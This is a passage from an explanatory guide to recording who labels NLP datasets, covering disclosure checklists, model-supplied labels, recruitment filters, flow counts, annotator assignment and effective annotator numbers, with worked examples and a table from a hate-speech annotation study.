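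Authors also have to make their answers public. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers at that conference and later ACL conferences would come with the completed checklist. Readers can check a "yes" against the section it refers to, which makes a false answer easier to spot.

| Form | Kind of answer | Who checks it | Compulsory at NeurIPS or ACL conferences in 2026? |
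|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdWorkSheets | Free text | No outside check | No |
| Data Cards | Free text, to questions the team chooses | No outside check. The playbook has a module on auditing | No |
| Hugging Face dataset card | Free text, with a few machine-readable fields | No required check of the annotator section | No |
| Croissant | Machine-readable file. The annotator fields hold free text, but version 1.1 can link structured data to each label | At NeurIPS, a validator and reviewers check that the required fields are there | Yes, for datasets in the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets Track, but without the demographics field |
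| ACL checklist | Yes or no, with a section number or free-text reason | Reviewers, and readers after publication | Yes, but authors may answer "no" with a reason |

### When a language model supplies the labels

All this assumes that annotators are people. CrowdWorkSheets has no question about models. The ACL checklist's questions on annotators are for authors who used humans, so if a language model labelled a whole dataset, the most relevant remaining question is a general one about AI assistants in "research, coding, or writing". That question doesn't specifically ask for the prompt, so an author could answer it by saying in one sentence that a chatbot labelled the data and corrected the grammar.

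NeurIPS asks for more detail, including a description of any language models authors used for classification or for a first round of labels. For synthetic data, authors should give the model's name and version, the prompting strategy, and any known demographic or cultural skews in its output. Where people reviewed a model's labels, authors should explain how the people and the model worked together. Croissant's 2024 vocabulary has a field for listing labelling software, and Croissant 1.1 can record which program and version produced a set of labels.

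NeurIPS also requires a yes-or-no field for synthetic data, and it isn't obvious what to answer for real tweets labelled by a model. According to *RAI Metadata*, the MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology's manual for a program that creates Croissant files, version 1.0 of the vocabulary has no term for synthetic data, so the program uses its own. Earlier releases of the program also read "false" as true if the creator had typed it in quotation marks.

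A model has no age, gender or native language, so when one labels a dataset, an entry under "annotator demographics" has to describe other people, perhaps those who checked the labels. Suppose a model labels 20,000 tweets and three graduate students check 500 of them. If the card says that the annotators were two women and a man in their twenties, that description applies only to the 500 tweets the students checked, or 2.5 per cent of the total.

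Even when people review every label, the model can influence the result. In the video study, Gutiérrez and colleagues found that annotators accepted 24 per cent of the model's suggested segments unchanged, relabelled about half and deleted none. Annotators who saw suggestions agreed with each other slightly more (0.67 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). The variety of labels hardly changed, so the suggestions seem to have mainly affected where people marked the start and end of events. With only 18 annotators, the study was too small to rule out subtler effects. A record of the volunteers' ages and genders is useful, but users also need to know which labels began as suggestions.

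The entry could also refer to the people whose writing and ratings trained the model. McMillan-Major and Bender ask for this, but users of a commercial model usually can't find out who these people were.

A third possibility, recording a persona from the prompt as the annotator's demographics, is misleading. If a prompt tells the model to answer as a 70-year-old woman from Lagos, and the dataset's creator records that age, gender and home, users would think that older women from Lagos had labelled the data when none had. The persona is part of the instructions, so it should be recorded with the prompt.

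Measuring whose judgements the model's labels resemble would be more informative. A dataset's creator could run the model on DICES-350, where people from several groups rated the same conversations, and see which group's ratings its labels match most closely. This would measure a bias in the labels, but it wouldn't make the model a member of that group.

Choosing a prompt can also act like an entrance test. A team that tries five prompts and keeps the one whose labels best match its own has selected for agreement with itself. NeurIPS asks for the prompting strategy authors used, but none of these forms has a question about prompts they tried and rejected.

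## What should a record of recruitment and selection contain?

A dataset does not show which prompts a team tried and rejected, or which annotators it rejected. A record of recruitment and selection should therefore name the recruitment channel, describe every filter with its threshold, and give the number of people who remained after each one.

### Where annotators come from

NLP researchers rely on crowdsourcing platforms much less than they used to. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined papers from the main NLP venues whose titles or abstracts mention human annotation. Crowdworkers did 46.7 per cent of the annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2021, but 25 per cent in papers from 2022 to 2025. The share that authors did themselves rose from 6.7 to 10.5 per cent. The largest category is now "other", at 53.1 per cent. It combines students, experts, hired assistants and colleagues, so the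 figures don't show how common each is.

Open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific accept almost anyone with a computer who meets their rules on age and country. They attract many people who need to work from home, including parents of young children and people with disabilities. Díaz and colleagues cite research from before 2022 in which women made up over 60 per cent of crowdworkers in the United States, while most crowdworkers elsewhere were men. Crowdworkers in the Global South tend to be young, male, educated and well off. The same platform can therefore supply mostly women or mostly men, depending on which countries a dataset's creator chooses.

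Many creators don't know this. For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 people who had posted AI-related tasks on such platforms, 46 of them on MTurk. Many thought of the workers as "the general public", and one admitted having "no idea" who was doing the tasks.

Managed vendors are companies that hire annotators and sell their work to clients. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) includes interviews with ten people who run such companies in countries including India, Kenya, Nepal and the Philippines. A vendor probably recruits mainly people who live where it has offices, and the client may never learn how it chose them. A dataset creator who uses a vendor should at least name it and pass on whatever it disclosed.

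On freelance marketplaces such as Upwork, clients can see each person's profile and earlier work, so they choose individuals instead of setting filters. This suits tasks that need expertise, although experts can still be hard to recruit. One dataset creator quoted in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) struggled to find medical specialists to label radiology images, even when offering $75 or $100 an hour. Creators also combine recruitment channels. For *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answered questions by searching the web, OpenAI got about a quarter of its data from ten Upwork freelancers and the rest from 46 people supplied by a vendor, Surge AI.

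Students and colleagues are easy to find and train, but they usually share an institution and a level of education, and often an age group. Authors who label their own data understand the task better than anyone, but they also hope for a particular result, so readers need to know that they did the labelling.

Community groups can reach people with experience that no platform lets researchers filter for. Díaz and colleagues cite a study in which hate speech labels informed by feminist and antiracist activists led to models better aligned with the task. But activists aren't a random sample of the people they campaign for, so the record should name the organisation as well as the community.

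### What each filter secures and whom it excludes

Dataset creators use country filters to find annotators with local knowledge. One person interviewed by Rothschild and colleagues wanted annotators who followed American news, so admitted only residents of the United States. Another, who wanted workers in Australia, Britain and the United States, posted tasks during working hours there. These methods exclude people who have the knowledge but live elsewhere. Workers can also get past a platform's filter by using software that disguises their location.

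*Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), which labels the warmth and competence that sentences convey about people, filtered Prolific participants by country of birth as well as country of residence. A dataset creator who requires the same country for both excludes all immigrants to that country, however long they have lived there.

Platforms also offer filters for age and education. Annotators for *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models judge charts, had to have a degree and be aged 20 to 50. The stated aim of the age limit was a "cognitively active and professionally engaged" pool. Readers can assess this reason only because the creators published it, and they may well reject it, since plenty of people over 50 can judge a chart.

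An approval filter admits only workers who have had a set share of their past tasks accepted by earlier clients. It is an easy way to find careful people, and thresholds vary widely. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) required 85 per cent, while *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* required at least 99. But earlier clients may have been unfair. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94 per cent of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid, often because the instructions were unclear. The filter is also hardest on newcomers. With a threshold of 98 per cent, three rejections exclude somebody who has done 100 tasks, but somebody who has done 10,000 still qualifies with 200. Many creators also require a minimum number of past tasks, which excludes all newcomers. In the interviews, the minimum ranged from 50 to 1,000.

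An approval rate can also overstate the quality of a worker's labelling. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, required MTurk workers to have 98 per cent approval and at least 1,000 past tasks. Agreement between annotators was still only 0.746 and 0.710 in the first two batches, though the researchers had expected about 0.80. Several of the busiest workers were labelling posts without reading them. The researchers say such workers keep high approval rates because many clients don't dare reject bad work, for fear of bad reviews in return.

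Language filters should ensure that annotators understand the text. Most rely on a proxy, such as a worker's own claim to be fluent or residence in an English-speaking country. These proxies can admit people who don't understand the text and exclude people who do. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), two people passed a filter for fluent English but then answered in Spanish, so the researchers excluded them. A filter for native speakers would exclude a Nigerian lawyer who grew up speaking Yoruba but has used English at work for twenty years. Rothschild and colleagues add that datasets can benefit from varied kinds of English, which such filters reduce. A short reading test in the variety of language found in the data would be more accurate than these proxies.

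Qualification tasks test people on the work itself. They are easiest to defend when nobody disputes the answers, as in *CounterCount* (2026), where annotators counted features of objects in pictures. Candidates had to get at least seven out of eight right (87.5 per cent). The researchers did not require a perfect score because it would have wrongly rejected about a fifth of excellent annotators. A quick calculation supports this estimate. Someone who gets each picture right 97 per cent of the time has a 78 per cent chance (0.97⁸) of getting all eight right, so 22 per cent of such people would fail.

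Some tests exclude far more candidates than others. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of generated images of words with two meanings, 6,477 of 7,765 crowdworkers (83 per cent) passed the training stage and went on to an exam. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, 167 of 787 candidates (21 per cent) passed a test based on 20 examples that experts had judged. Most of the people Rothschild and colleagues interviewed didn't pay candidates to take qualification tests, so their tests also excluded anyone who couldn't afford to work unpaid.

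When creators score candidates by agreement with their own answers, as in the Wikipedia study, the share of contested items in the test can matter as much as the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 75 per cent, and a candidate agrees with the creators on 90 per cent of plain cases and 40 per cent of contested ones. The candidate's expected score is 80 per cent, a pass, if a fifth of the items are contested, but 65 per cent, a fail, if half are. If the record gives the pass mark but not the items, readers can't tell which of these tests the creators used.

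Dataset creators can remove labellers after the work is done to catch people who pass a test and then stop trying. They look for unusual speed, a repeated answer or low agreement with other labellers. Speed is a poor sign of carelessness in experienced workers, because somebody who draws boxes around objects all day will be much faster than a researcher who set the minimum time after drawing a few.

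Agreement rules differ in strictness. In the Brexit study, the researchers removed workers who agreed with the majority on fewer than a quarter of posts, a rule lenient enough to spare most honest dissenters. From the twelfth batch on, they admitted only workers who had already labelled at least 20 posts and agreed with the majority at least half the time, which excluded all new workers and anyone who often dissented.

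### A flow count for the Lagos comments

Suppose the British team in the earlier example accepts the newspaper's advice, advertises in Nigeria as well as Britain, and has the comments labelled again. It invites 400 people in each country and this time requires 98 per cent approval on at least 500 past tasks. It keeps the ten-comment test, and at the end it removes people who often disagreed with the majority.

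| Stage | Living in Britain | Living in Nigeria | Total | Share living in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 400 | 400 | 800 | 50% |
| Applied | 160 | 160 | 320 | 50% |
| Met the approval filter | 130 | 60 | 190 | 32% |
| Passed the test | 110 | 24 | 134 | 18% |
| Labels kept | 106 | 14 | 120 | 12% |

A data statement based on the last row would report that 14 of 120 annotators live in Nigeria. A reader would probably conclude that few Nigerians wanted the work, although they applied at the same rate as people in Britain. The team would also have ended up with 106 annotators in Britain and 14 in Nigeria if it had invited 400 people in Britain and only 53 in Nigeria, and people from both countries had got through every stage at the British rate.

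The two processes need different remedies. In the first, inviting another 400 Nigerians would add only about 14 annotators, so the team would do better to change its filters. The approval rule excluded 100 Nigerian applicants, probably because many were new to the platform. The team could replace the minimum number of tasks with a paid trial for newcomers, and could have Nigerian readers write the test's answer key. In the second process, the team should invite more Nigerians.

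The last step removed only 14 people, but ten of them were Nigerian. By then 82 per cent of the pool lived in Britain. If three people judge each comment and the platform assigns them at random, a Nigerian annotator will work with two British residents about two thirds of the time. If the Nigerian annotator reads a joke one way and the British residents read it another, the British reading will be the majority. So when a filter depends on agreement within the pool, it becomes more likely to remove members of a group that earlier filters have already reduced.

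A flow count doesn't explain why people failed. Some of the ten Nigerians may have been careless, and with numbers this small, chance could account for part of the difference. The team would have to look at their answers to find out, but without the count it wouldn't know there was a difference to investigate.

Totals are also less informative without the make-up of the pool. A reader who sees that "787 took the test and 167 passed" can tell how selective the test was but not whom it excluded.

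### How OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) contains an unusually detailed account of selection. It describes InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained on people's demonstrations of good answers and their rankings of model outputs. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a vendor. Because some of the prompts were sensitive, it wanted people who were good at recognising and handling such material, and it judged candidates on four criteria:

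- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to arouse strong negative feelings, for instance by being toxic, sexual or political
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of model outputs by overall quality
- how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7
- for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech

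The cutoffs were 75 per cent agreement on the first two criteria and a score of 6 on the third. OpenAI calls them "soft", and the researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised data. The fourth criterion was a substitute for choosing people by demographic background. OpenAI said it couldn't legally hire contractors on that basis, but it wanted a team that could collectively recognise offensive speech about many groups.

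Three of the four selection criteria depended on the researchers' own judgement, including their taste in answers, so the labellers who trained the model already tended to share that taste. OpenAI also published the results of a voluntary survey of the labellers, in which about three quarters of respondents were under 35 and none was 65 or over. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American at 17 per cent.

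But only 19 people, about half the team, answered the survey, and all of them had already passed the screening. The account doesn't include the number of candidates or any information about those who failed. If OpenAI had offered the same anonymous survey to every candidate before the screening, it could have compared those who passed with those who failed without using anyone's background to make a decision.

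OpenAI had one check on the effect of its screening. It used the same vendors to hire a second group of annotators, who took no screening test and produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate as the screened team, which suggests that the screening didn't produce a model that only the screened team liked. The result is weaker evidence about people whom neither vendor would have reached.

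### Screening for quality or for agreement

Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023), in *A hunt for the Snark*, conducted 16 interviews and surveyed 44 people who work on machine learning. They found that practitioners had a nuanced understanding of annotator diversity but rarely designed their datasets to account for it. Practitioners gave practical reasons, such as not being able to see how annotators were hired, and conceptual ones, such as the difficulty of deciding which differences between people matter for a given task.

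Kapania and colleagues argue that a deeper reason is the value practitioners place on neutrality and objectivity. Many treated diversity as a kind of bias, a source of variation to correct. Somebody who thinks this way sees no harm in an agreement filter, because they believe the people it removes were making the data worse. The sample is small and can't show how common this attitude is, but the attitude helps to explain why creators readily describe their quality checks and seldom consider whom those checks remove.

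There is still a good case for strict screening. The Brexit study shows that people who don't read the text can have nearly perfect approval records, and including them makes a pool noisier without adding another point of view. Screening can also save money. One of the people Rothschild and colleagues interviewed paid extra for workers with MTurk's "Master" qualification and found it cheaper overall because the results were much better. When a task has a correct answer, as counting does, testing whether workers give that answer measures their skill.

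On subjective tasks, agreement can measure workers' opinions as well as their accuracy. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues had 109 MTurk workers label tweets for misogynistic hate speech, then compared their labels with those of two of the researchers and a legal expert. How well workers matched the expert labels varied with their politics, personality and sexist attitudes. Keeping only the workers who scored well would have changed the political make-up of the pool along with its accuracy.

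Whether that would be a fault depends on what the labels are for. If they should apply a definition of hate speech from law or a company's rules, then matching an expert who knows the definition is a sign of competence, and a worker whose sexist attitudes lead them to miss obvious abuse is doing the job badly. If the labels should show how the public perceives abuse, the same worker is part of the public, and removing them biases the result. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that their expert labels aren't equivalent to the truth, because the definition of hate speech is so nuanced. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on annotation from 2020 to 2025, object more broadly that the usual idea of "ground truth" wrongly treats human disagreement as technical noise.

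Creators can reduce the conflict by testing attention separately from opinion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), in which people labelled quotations about subjects such as vaccination, took four test questions from examples on which annotators had agreed strongly in an earlier round. A careful person should get these right whatever their views, although the earlier agreement shows only that the people in that round saw them the same way. Creators can also skip agreement screening, as Anthropic did in 2022 according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025). It instead chose the most prolific workers, which favours people with a lot of time.

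Creators can also use filters to make a pool of participants more diverse. For *Label from Somewhere*, the researchers recruited in several rounds, adjusting the filters between rounds to get a broader mix of genders, ethnicities and people with and without disabilities. Such changes make a record more important, because a single list of filters wouldn't describe how all the participants were selected.

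### The minimum a reader needs

CrowdWorkSheets already has questions about whom creators wanted and whom they screened out. To judge the selection, a reader also needs numbers and the tests themselves. The minimum is:

- **The channel and the offer.** The platform, vendor or organisation, the countries, the dates and the pay. If there were several channels, the number of people and the share of labels from each.
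- **Every filter, in order.** The threshold and the reason for it, including filters that the platform or vendor applied and any changes between rounds.
- **The test.** The items or a fair sample of them, who wrote the answers, the pass mark and whether candidates were paid.
- **The flow count.** The number of people at each stage, from invitation to kept labels.
- **The make-up of the pool at each stage.** This needs to cover only the characteristics likely to affect the labels. For the Lagos comments, these would include country and knowledge of Nigerian Pidgin.
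- **Removals after the work.** The rule, and how many people and labels it removed.

Some creators won't be able to fill in every line. On an open platform, nobody may know how many people saw the task, so the count has to start with those who opened it or took the test. Some questions about annotators' personal lives may also be illegal in certain countries, as one creator pointed out in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*. As in a data statement, the creator should record these gaps by writing "not known" or "not asked" next to the stage.

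## Why does it matter which annotator labelled which item?

A flow count ends with the number of people whose labels the creators kept. It doesn't show how many items each person labelled, or which ones. Two datasets with the same annotator pool can have different labels if their creators divide the work differently.

### How items reach annotators

When a program assigns annotators to items at random, each annotator gets the same mix of items apart from chance differences, even on characteristics the dataset's creators never considered.

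Many creators hand out fixed batches instead, because these are easier to manage. The datasheet for *dopanim*, a dataset of photographs of look-alike animals (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024), describes the assignment rule, although no datasheet question covers it. The creators divided the training images into ten batches and assigned these by hand to 20 student assistants. Batches do little harm if the creators shuffle the items first. But if each batch holds the comments on one news article, its annotators see only the discussion of that article.

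Open platforms often work on a first come, first served basis, so fast workers and people with free time do most of the labelling.

Routing means assigning items to annotators with a suitable language, expertise or identity. For *Improving Multilingual Social Media Insights* (2025), a commercial team in Singapore labelled the Chinese, Malay and Indonesian comments, and three in-house researchers labelled the English ones. In the *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments* (2021), all the annotators identified as LGBT+ or as allies. Routing is often the best choice, since annotators need to understand the language they are labelling, but it makes annotators harder to compare.

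Assignment can also depend on earlier answers. For *DravidianCodeMix* (2021), a dataset of YouTube comments that mix languages, two people first labelled each sentence, and their label stood if they agreed. If they disagreed, a third person labelled it, and if all three answers differed, two more people did. This directs extra effort to the disputed sentences, but an annotator who labels only those will seem unusually prone to disagreement.

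### Stricter annotators or worse comments?

Suppose Ada and Ben each label 100 comments. Ada marks 40 as abusive and Ben marks 20. Ada may be stricter, or she may have had worse comments. A simple model treats each label as a sum:

label = annotator's strictness + item's severity + chance

The gap between their averages is then the difference in their strictness plus the difference in the average severity of their comments. If they had no comments in common, we can't tell from the labels how much of the 20-point gap comes from each. Random assignment makes the difference in severity small when both people label many comments. Overlap, where both label the same comments, removes it. If Ada and Ben label the same 50 comments, and she marks 15 and he marks 14, most of the original gap probably came from differences in the comments' severity.

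The same problem affects any comparison of people who did different work. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four people attempted tasks on websites, and their success rates on first attempts under normal conditions ranged from 60 to 89 per cent. They may not have covered the same websites and levels of difficulty, so the gap doesn't show that they differed in skill.

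In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), two people rated some of the same items, so the researchers could estimate how much ratings varied between items and how much they varied between annotators. In five of seven categories, the variation between items was larger. For sensitive content, the standard deviation was 1.50 between items and 0.31 between annotators.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found a real case of confusion between the two. They analysed four datasets of harmful language with annotator-level labels and background information. In one of them, Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to comments full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. When the researchers looked at the comments, they traced the pattern to which annotators had happened to label which items. Those comments had more Hindu annotators than other comments did, and these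 annotators tended to rate them as not hateful. A user of the dataset could easily have taken this for a fact about Hindus, and a model trained on the labels might learn to treat misspelling as a sign that a comment is harmless.

To separate the two sources, Maurer and colleagues gave every annotator and every item its own baseline in their statistical model. Without annotator baselines, fifty labels from one strict woman would be counted as fifty independent pieces of evidence about women. With the baselines included, no background characteristic had a clear effect on its own in the two datasets that they analysed whole. An earlier study of one of these datasets had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that the annotator baselines may explain the difference.

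However, an annotator's strictness can vary with the kind of item. In one dataset, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. Creators who want to compare annotators should therefore have them overlap on several kinds of item, not just a few easy ones. Maurer and colleagues couldn't test whether batches had affected the labels, because none of the four datasets includes batch identifiers. For one dataset, they reconstructed batches by looking for items that the same set of people had labelled.

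Small panels make the problem worse. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) used two panels of three people, which labelled separate sets of items, and did not pool their results. In one panel, agreement was about 8 points lower on items with misleading context. The whole drop came from six items on which a unanimous vote became two to one, so one annotator changing their votes could account for it.

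### How many annotators does a dataset really have?

A dataset may list 50 annotators and still reflect the judgement of only a few. The effective number of annotators corrects for unequal workloads:

effective number = 1 / Σp²

Here p is each person's share of the labels, and Σ adds up the squares of all the shares. If 50 people contribute equally, each share is 0.02, the squares add up to 0.02, and the effective number is 50. Now suppose 5 of the 50 supply 80 per cent of the labels in equal shares, and the other 45 split the rest equally.

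- Each of the five has a share of 0.16, and their squares add up to 0.128.
- Each of the 45 has a share of about 0.0044, and their squares add up to about 0.0009.
- The total is 0.1289, so the effective number is about 7.8.

The sum of squares is also the chance that two labels picked at random come from the same person, here about one in eight. If annotators' strictness varies independently from person to person, the average strictness of this dataset depends on who happened to be recruited as much as it would if about eight people had shared the work equally. The first Lagos pool had 38 people, five of whom did half the work. If that half was split equally among the five, and the rest equally among the other 33, the effective number was about 17.

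A user can calculate the effective number of annotators from the average number of labels per person and the standard deviation. It equals the number of annotators divided by (1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation divided by the average. Herde and colleagues give these statistics for their own dataset and several older ones, and the last column shows the effective numbers calculated from them.

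| Dataset | Annotators | Labels per annotator (average ± standard deviation) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music clips sorted by genre | 42 | 67 ± 106 | 12 |
| Short texts sorted into positive and negative | 203 | 137 ± 346 | 28 |
| dopanim | 20 | 2,602 ± 1,255 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10H, small photographs of objects | 2,571 | 200 ± 0 | 2,571 |

The 20 student assistants rank above the 42 people who labelled music. In CIFAR-10H, each person labelled 200 pictures, so no one contributed more labels than anyone else.

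The effective number of annotators can be high for a whole dataset but low for part of it. If 100 people share the English comments and two label all the Malay ones, the effective number for Malay is at most two. The formula also treats annotators as independent, so it may overstate the variety among 30 students from one seminar.

### When a model learns the annotator

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested what happens when a few people produce most of a dataset. The crowdworkers they studied wrote questions or sentences instead of labelling existing ones. Five of the 132 writers of CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, produced about 70 per cent of it. The reported shares imply that its effective number of writers is at most about 10. The figure is at most about 13 of 84 for OpenBookQA, another set of questions, and at most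 about 67 of 380 for MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs.

The researchers first gave a language model, BERT, the identity of each example's writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA and by less than two points on MNLI and CommonsenseQA, though the CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance. They then used the model to predict the writer from the text alone. It identified the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers well, with scores of 0.76 to 0.91 out of 1, but did poorly on MNLI.

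The third test was whether a model could handle examples by writers who were absent from its training data. The researchers trained it without the work of five less prolific writers, tested it on that work, and compared the result with that of a random split. They repeated this with five different groups. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower every time, by 12 to 23 points on average. On the other two datasets, it was lower in only about half the cases.

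Geva and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar writers had just written harder questions. For each of the most prolific writers in turn, they moved 10 to 30 per cent of the writer's examples into the training data, without enlarging the training set. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but changed only marginally on MNLI. On the first two datasets, the model was probably picking up the writers' habits, because a few examples from the same writer would not have made hard questions so much easier.

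These results apply most directly to written examples, because someone who only ticks boxes leaves no phrasing to recognise. But a model can also learn annotators' habits when the way items are assigned reveals who labelled them. In the multilingual comment dataset, the language of a comment shows which team labelled it, so a model could learn the in-house researchers' habits for English and the commercial team's for Malay. This would raise its score on a test set labelled by the same teams. Geva and colleagues recommend assigning different people to produce the training and test sets.

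### Who sits on each panel

Most items get only a few labels, so a group can be well represented in the annotator pool but absent from most items. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of a large pool, and a program draws three annotators at random for each item. The chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. The chance that two or all three belong to it is 2.8 per cent.

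| Annotators per item | No one from the group | Some, but in the minority | Majority from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 38.7% | 61.2% | 0.1% |

A larger panel is more likely to include someone from the group, but the group is less likely to be able to decide the label. Dataset creators would need 29 annotators per item for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one member of the group. If they then take a majority vote, the extra votes almost never change the result.

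All this assumes that annotators are assigned to items at random. Members of the group might instead all be online in the same hour and label the same items. In a dataset of 1,000 items with three labels each, suppose the group supplies 300 of the 3,000 labels. Random assignment would give it a majority on about 28 items, but in this case it supplies all three labels on 100 items and none on the other 900. A data statement would give identical demographics for both datasets.

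Creators can also reserve places for a particular group of annotators. In the relabelled Lagos dataset, 14 of the 120 annotators live in Nigeria, and the team could reserve one of the three places on each of the 2,000 comments for them. Each of them would then label about 143 comments, against 38 for each annotator in Britain, and the effective number of annotators would fall from 120 under equal shares to about 82. The Nigerian annotator would also be outvoted whenever the two annotators in Britain agreed on a different label. Reserved places are therefore much more useful if the team publishes the individual labels.

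### What a majority vote removes

Majority voting works well when there is a correct answer and people make different mistakes. In the dopanim dataset, individual annotators named the right animal about 67 per cent of the time, while the majority vote of about five annotators was right 81 per cent of the time. For subjective tasks, the vote can remove considered opinions as well as mistakes.

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether some groups of annotators agree with the majority label less than others. In the sentiment dataset, agreement averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The gap was statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

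The way texts were assigned to annotators limits what this result can show. Annotators labelled an average of 40 texts each, so their individual scores are imprecise. If White and Black annotators labelled different texts, the texts may account for some of the gap between the groups. The researchers also had to leave out groups with fewer than 50 annotators, such as the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander participants, although the smallest groups are the most likely to be outvoted.

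Annotator-level labels let users decide how to aggregate the labels, though they don't solve the problem of small numbers. One user may want a majority vote, another the share of annotators who objected, and a third a model that predicts each annotator separately. A user who has only the final label can do none of this. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite research in which predicting each annotator separately gave better estimates of uncertainty without any significant loss of accuracy. Releasing annotator-level labels does create some risk to annotators' privacy.

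Annotator identifiers also let users calculate the effective number of annotators and see which annotators labelled the same items. But users can't tell from the identifiers how the creators assigned the items. If five people labelled most of the Pidgin comments, the creators may have chosen them for their knowledge of Pidgin, or those five may just have been online at the time.

### A well-reported dataset

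*Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* (Haber, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes 15,000 Reddit comments, mostly in Indonesian and Malay, labelled for online attacks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce parts of the paper as an example of comprehensive reporting. The paper reports that 14 annotators came through Upwork, passed screening and were trained, and it gives their ages, genders, nationalities, ethnicities and languages. They labelled the comments in six batches, with 10 to 14 people working on each batch and three labelling each comment. The creators released all the labels with anonymised identifiers.

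The paper doesn't report how the creators chose the three annotators for each comment, or how many comments each annotator labelled. This matters most for Malay. Twelve of the 14 annotators had native or near-native Indonesian, but only six had intermediate or better Malay, and the final labels class 1,635 comments as Malay. If the creators drew three annotators at random from all 14 for each comment, about 250 of those comments (15 per cent) would have had no annotator with that level of Malay, and only 38 per cent would have had at least two. Indonesian and Malay are very similar, so the other annotators may have understood most of what they read. The creators may also have assigned the Malay comments to annotators who knew the language. A reader can't check this because the paper gives language skills only as totals, not by annotator identifier.

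The batches can't all have contained the same mixture of comments, because the creators selected comments in three ways. They picked the first 9,000 by keyword, the next 5,000 in two rounds using a model trained on the labels for the first 9,000, and the last 1,000 at random. As many as four people sat out some batches, and their rates of finding attacks may differ from their colleagues' just because they saw a different mixture. With a batch number beside each label and a sentence on how comments were shared out within a batch, readers could have resolved most of these uncertainties.

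### What an assignment record should contain

Even the detailed scheme that Kunilovskaya and colleagues used to assess papers, with 26 categories, has none for the assignment rule. A record of assignment should contain:

- the rule, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, with any changes between rounds
- how the creators made up the batches
- the number of labels per item, and what led to extra ones
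- the number of labels per annotator, any cap, and the effective number for the whole dataset and its main parts
- how many items different annotators had in common
- for any group likely to judge differently, the share of items with no member and the share with a majority
- how the creators turned individual labels into final ones, including ties
- whether the same people labelled the training and test sets

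The label file should give an annotator identifier, an item identifier, a batch number and a timestamp for each label. Herde and colleagues release all of these except the batch number, along with how long each label took. They also had annotators label several images twice, so a user can distinguish annotators who disagree with others from those who label the same image inconsistently.

For the relabelled Lagos comments, the written part could be as short as this:

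> We shuffled the 2,000 comments, and the platform drew three annotators at random for each. Each of the 120 annotators labelled 50 comments, so the effective number of annotators is 120. Of the comments, 1,373 had no annotator living in Nigeria, and 71 had a majority who lived there. We used the majority answer among each comment's three annotators, and ties were impossible. We have not divided the comments into training and test sets.

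The newspaper's editors would learn from the third sentence that more than two thirds of the comments had no annotator living in Nigeria. They could then ask the team to send those comments to Nigerian readers first.

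## How can a record of annotators reveal a representational gap?

The assignment record for the Lagos comments would worry the newspaper's editors because they know who reads their site. Someone using the dataset for another purpose would have to work out whether 14 annotators in Nigeria out of 120 is too few. The record shows the makeup of the annotator pool, but not whose judgement the labels should reflect (the reference population). The user has to choose that population, compare each group's share of it with the group's share of the pool, and judge whether the difference would have changed the labels.

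### Opinions and rules

How a record of annotators can reveal a representational gap depends first on what the annotators had to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive tasks, in which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive tasks, in which they apply a rule set out in guidelines. As with agreement filters, the right choice between the two depends on what the labels are for.

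To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group used detailed guidelines to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition.

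| Group | Average agreement between annotators | Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Own views | 74% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

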